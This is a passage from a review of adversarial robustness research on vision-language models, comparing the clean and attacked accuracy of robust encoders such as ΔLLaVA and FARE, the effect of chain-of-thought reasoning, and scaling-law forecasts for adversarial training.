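| ScienceQA with images | 68.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 1% |
| POPE (F1) | 84.8 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 1% |
| GQA | 61.8 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 5% |
| MME (perception part) | 1,441.5 | 1,399.0 | 1,325.5 | 5% |
| VQAv2 | 75.9 | 74.1 | 69.4 | 6% |
| TextVQA | 45.1 | 44.5 | 38.9 | 13% |

(On VizWiz, both versions score slightly higher than ΔLLaVA.)

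The two versions of Δ²LLaVA start from the same encoder and differ only in the strength of the training attack, so unequal size and data can't explain the last column. As with FARE and TeCoA, the stronger attack reduces accuracy about twice as much on TextVQA as on VQAv2, in relative terms, and no more on GQA's multi-step questions than on VQAv2. Broad training data therefore did not change which tasks lose the most accuracy. It made the loss small at 4/255, but part of the loss returned when the attack radius doubled.

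Under an attack at 8/255, the stronger tuning raised accuracy from 41.1% to 52.4% on VQAv2, but only from 17.7% to 22.5% on TextVQA, which tests reading. That 4.8-point gain is smaller than the six points of clean accuracy lost on TextVQA.

This kind of tuning works only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP, the average captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and question-answering accuracy also fell, as described earlier. Under their strongest attack at 8/255, the captioning score fell from 1.1 to 0 and question-answering accuracy stayed at 0. With AdvXLCLIP-L, which was already robust, the same tuning lowered average question-answering accuracy on clean images only from 51.9% to 49.4%, and raised it under that attack from 25.9% to 30.2%.

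The two teams differ on whether to keep training the encoder. Malik and colleagues got the best results by freezing it. Training it further raised clean scores slightly but lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang and colleagues updated their encoder slowly and still gained robustness, but they don't report results for a frozen version.

### Does longer reasoning make up for a weaker encoder?

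Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique called chain of thought. This could partly make up for a weaker encoder if several vague clues together identify an object. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested the technique on 200 photographs similar to those in ImageNet. Each question offered 30 possible labels, and the models answered either at once or after up to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. The attacked versions of the photographs, with a radius of 16/255, had been designed to fool other models.

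| Model | Clean, direct answer | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE2 | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Δ²LLaVA, 8/255 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning raised all three models' scores on clean images by about ten points, but the robust models still trailed ordinary LLaVA. Without reasoning, Δ²LLaVA was 7.5 points behind and FARE2 was 8 points behind. With reasoning, the gaps were 9.5 and 11 points. Each score is based on only 200 images and has a sampling error of about three points, so the gaps may not have widened. But these results don't suggest that reasoning restores what the encoder has lost. A robust model with reasoning does score slightly higher than an ordinary model without it, which may be good enough for some users.

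On attacked images, reasoning added about ten points for the robust models and 6.5 for the ordinary one. McDonald and colleagues propose that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked image resemble what the model saw in training. In a further experiment that fits this idea, they added a true description of the object to the question and attacked four images at a radius of 64/255 until the models gave a wrong shape, colour or texture. Repeating the description five times raised the average number of attack steps needed from 25 to 63 for Δ²LLaVA, but only from 6 to 7 for ordinary LLaVA.

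They also adversarially fine-tuned the encoder of InternVL 3.5, a newer model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning clearly improved its accuracy on attacked images only after this fine-tuning, because reasoning can use visual details the encoder has registered but can't supply missing ones. In one example, an attacked photograph of a weevil, the insect's long snout came up 28 times in the fine-tuned version's reasoning. It came up four times in the original version's reasoning, which described the snout as absent and ended in the wrong answer.

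The answer in all of these tests is an object's name or a simple property. None of them measures whether reasoning makes up for lost detail on TextVQA or chart questions, where it might even reduce accuracy if several steps depend on one misread number.

### How much further could scale go?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how adversarial training improves with size. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and fitted a formula to the results. For perfectly realistic synthetic images, it becomes

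$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, E, is the loss that remains however large they become.

The formula helped Bartoldson and colleagues choose efficient combinations of network and dataset. Their best network still topped RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in 2026. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with less computation, scored 0.6 points lower in clean accuracy and 2.1 points lower in robust accuracy. So scale raised both, although they put the best ordinary networks near 100% on clean images.

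The forecast for robust accuracy is much less encouraging. One fit puts E, the floor of the loss, at 0.48 and the lowest loss achievable with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations at 0.53. The best network used a little over 10²¹, so thousands of times more computation would bring the loss close to its floor. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics chips. That figure extrapolates over nearly nine orders of magnitude, so it is best read as a sign that matching people is far out of reach with current methods. The fitted loss combines performance on clean and attacked images, so it doesn't separately forecast the drop in clean accuracy.

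Part of the remaining error seems to come from the attack itself. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Even if they labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be only 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of these images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like another. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. Tramèr and colleagues described the same problem on MNIST, but here it occurs at the usual radius for photographs. If a change of 8/255 can alter which of ten broad classes a thumbnail shows, it might more easily erase the difference between two similar classes, and more training data would not help with that. Nobody has measured how often this happens with cars or text.

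Later studies extend the picture only a little:

- Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, turned to ImageNet, where earlier attempts to use synthetic images had brought limited gains. As they scaled up training, the loss began to oscillate and the networks overfitted, so the CIFAR-10 formula may not transfer directly.
- Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 mostly ordinary models on visible changes, such as coloured masks. Ten times more training data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3 points and a tenfold larger model by about 13, but these results don't cover small pixel changes.
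- *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that larger text classifiers needed fewer examples to become robust without losing more than two points of clean accuracy, although each example cost more computation.

### Is the clean loss really close to zero?

ΔLLaVA's encoder has roughly twice as many parameters as the CLIP encoder in the ordinary LLaVA. Comparing the two AdvXLCLIP encoders gives a rough estimate of how much size matters: the larger, H, scores 3.3 points higher than L on TextVQA and 1.1 points higher on OK-VQA. If size helps ΔCLIP as much, its one-point loss on TextVQA would be about four points at equal size, or 9%. AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as CLIP, also loses 9% on TextVQA, compared with 4% on OK-VQA. With 500 images per benchmark, these percentages are imprecise, and the training data still differs from CLIP's, but a loss of several percent on reading is more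 plausible than no loss.

The training data could bias the comparison in either direction. DataComp-1B and the synthetic captions may have made ΔCLIP better at reading and worse on unusual photographs than it would have been with OpenAI's data. A comparison with an ordinary H-size encoder, trained on the same images and captions in the same three stages, would settle both questions. Without that comparison, ΔLLaVA's results show that a robust model can match a widely used ordinary one on these benchmarks, but not that adversarial training does not reduce accuracy.

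Adversarial training also takes more computation. By the earlier estimate, the attacks multiplied the computation needed to train ΔCLIP by about 3.5, enough to train an ordinary encoder on about 3.5 times as many images. Short fine-tuning with FARE takes far less. Few groups have the computing power to train a new encoder for every task, but anyone can reuse a published one.

ΔLLaVA is also far from fully robust, especially on questions that require reading text in images. In separate tests, an attack at 4/255 lowered its accuracy by a relative 20% on VQAv2 (from 74.8% to 59.6%) and 30% on TextVQA (from 42.7% to 29.8%). At 8/255, the relative drops were 45% and 59%. Its 41.1% on VQAv2 at that radius is slightly below what an old network scored from the questions alone. After web-scale training, much of the difficulty with text therefore appears on attacked images rather than clean ones.

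The clean tests leave out the same benchmarks as the earlier studies, including those on charts. Small errors in reading a chart could add up, so a model with no measurable loss on GQA could still do noticeably worse on a page of dense figures.
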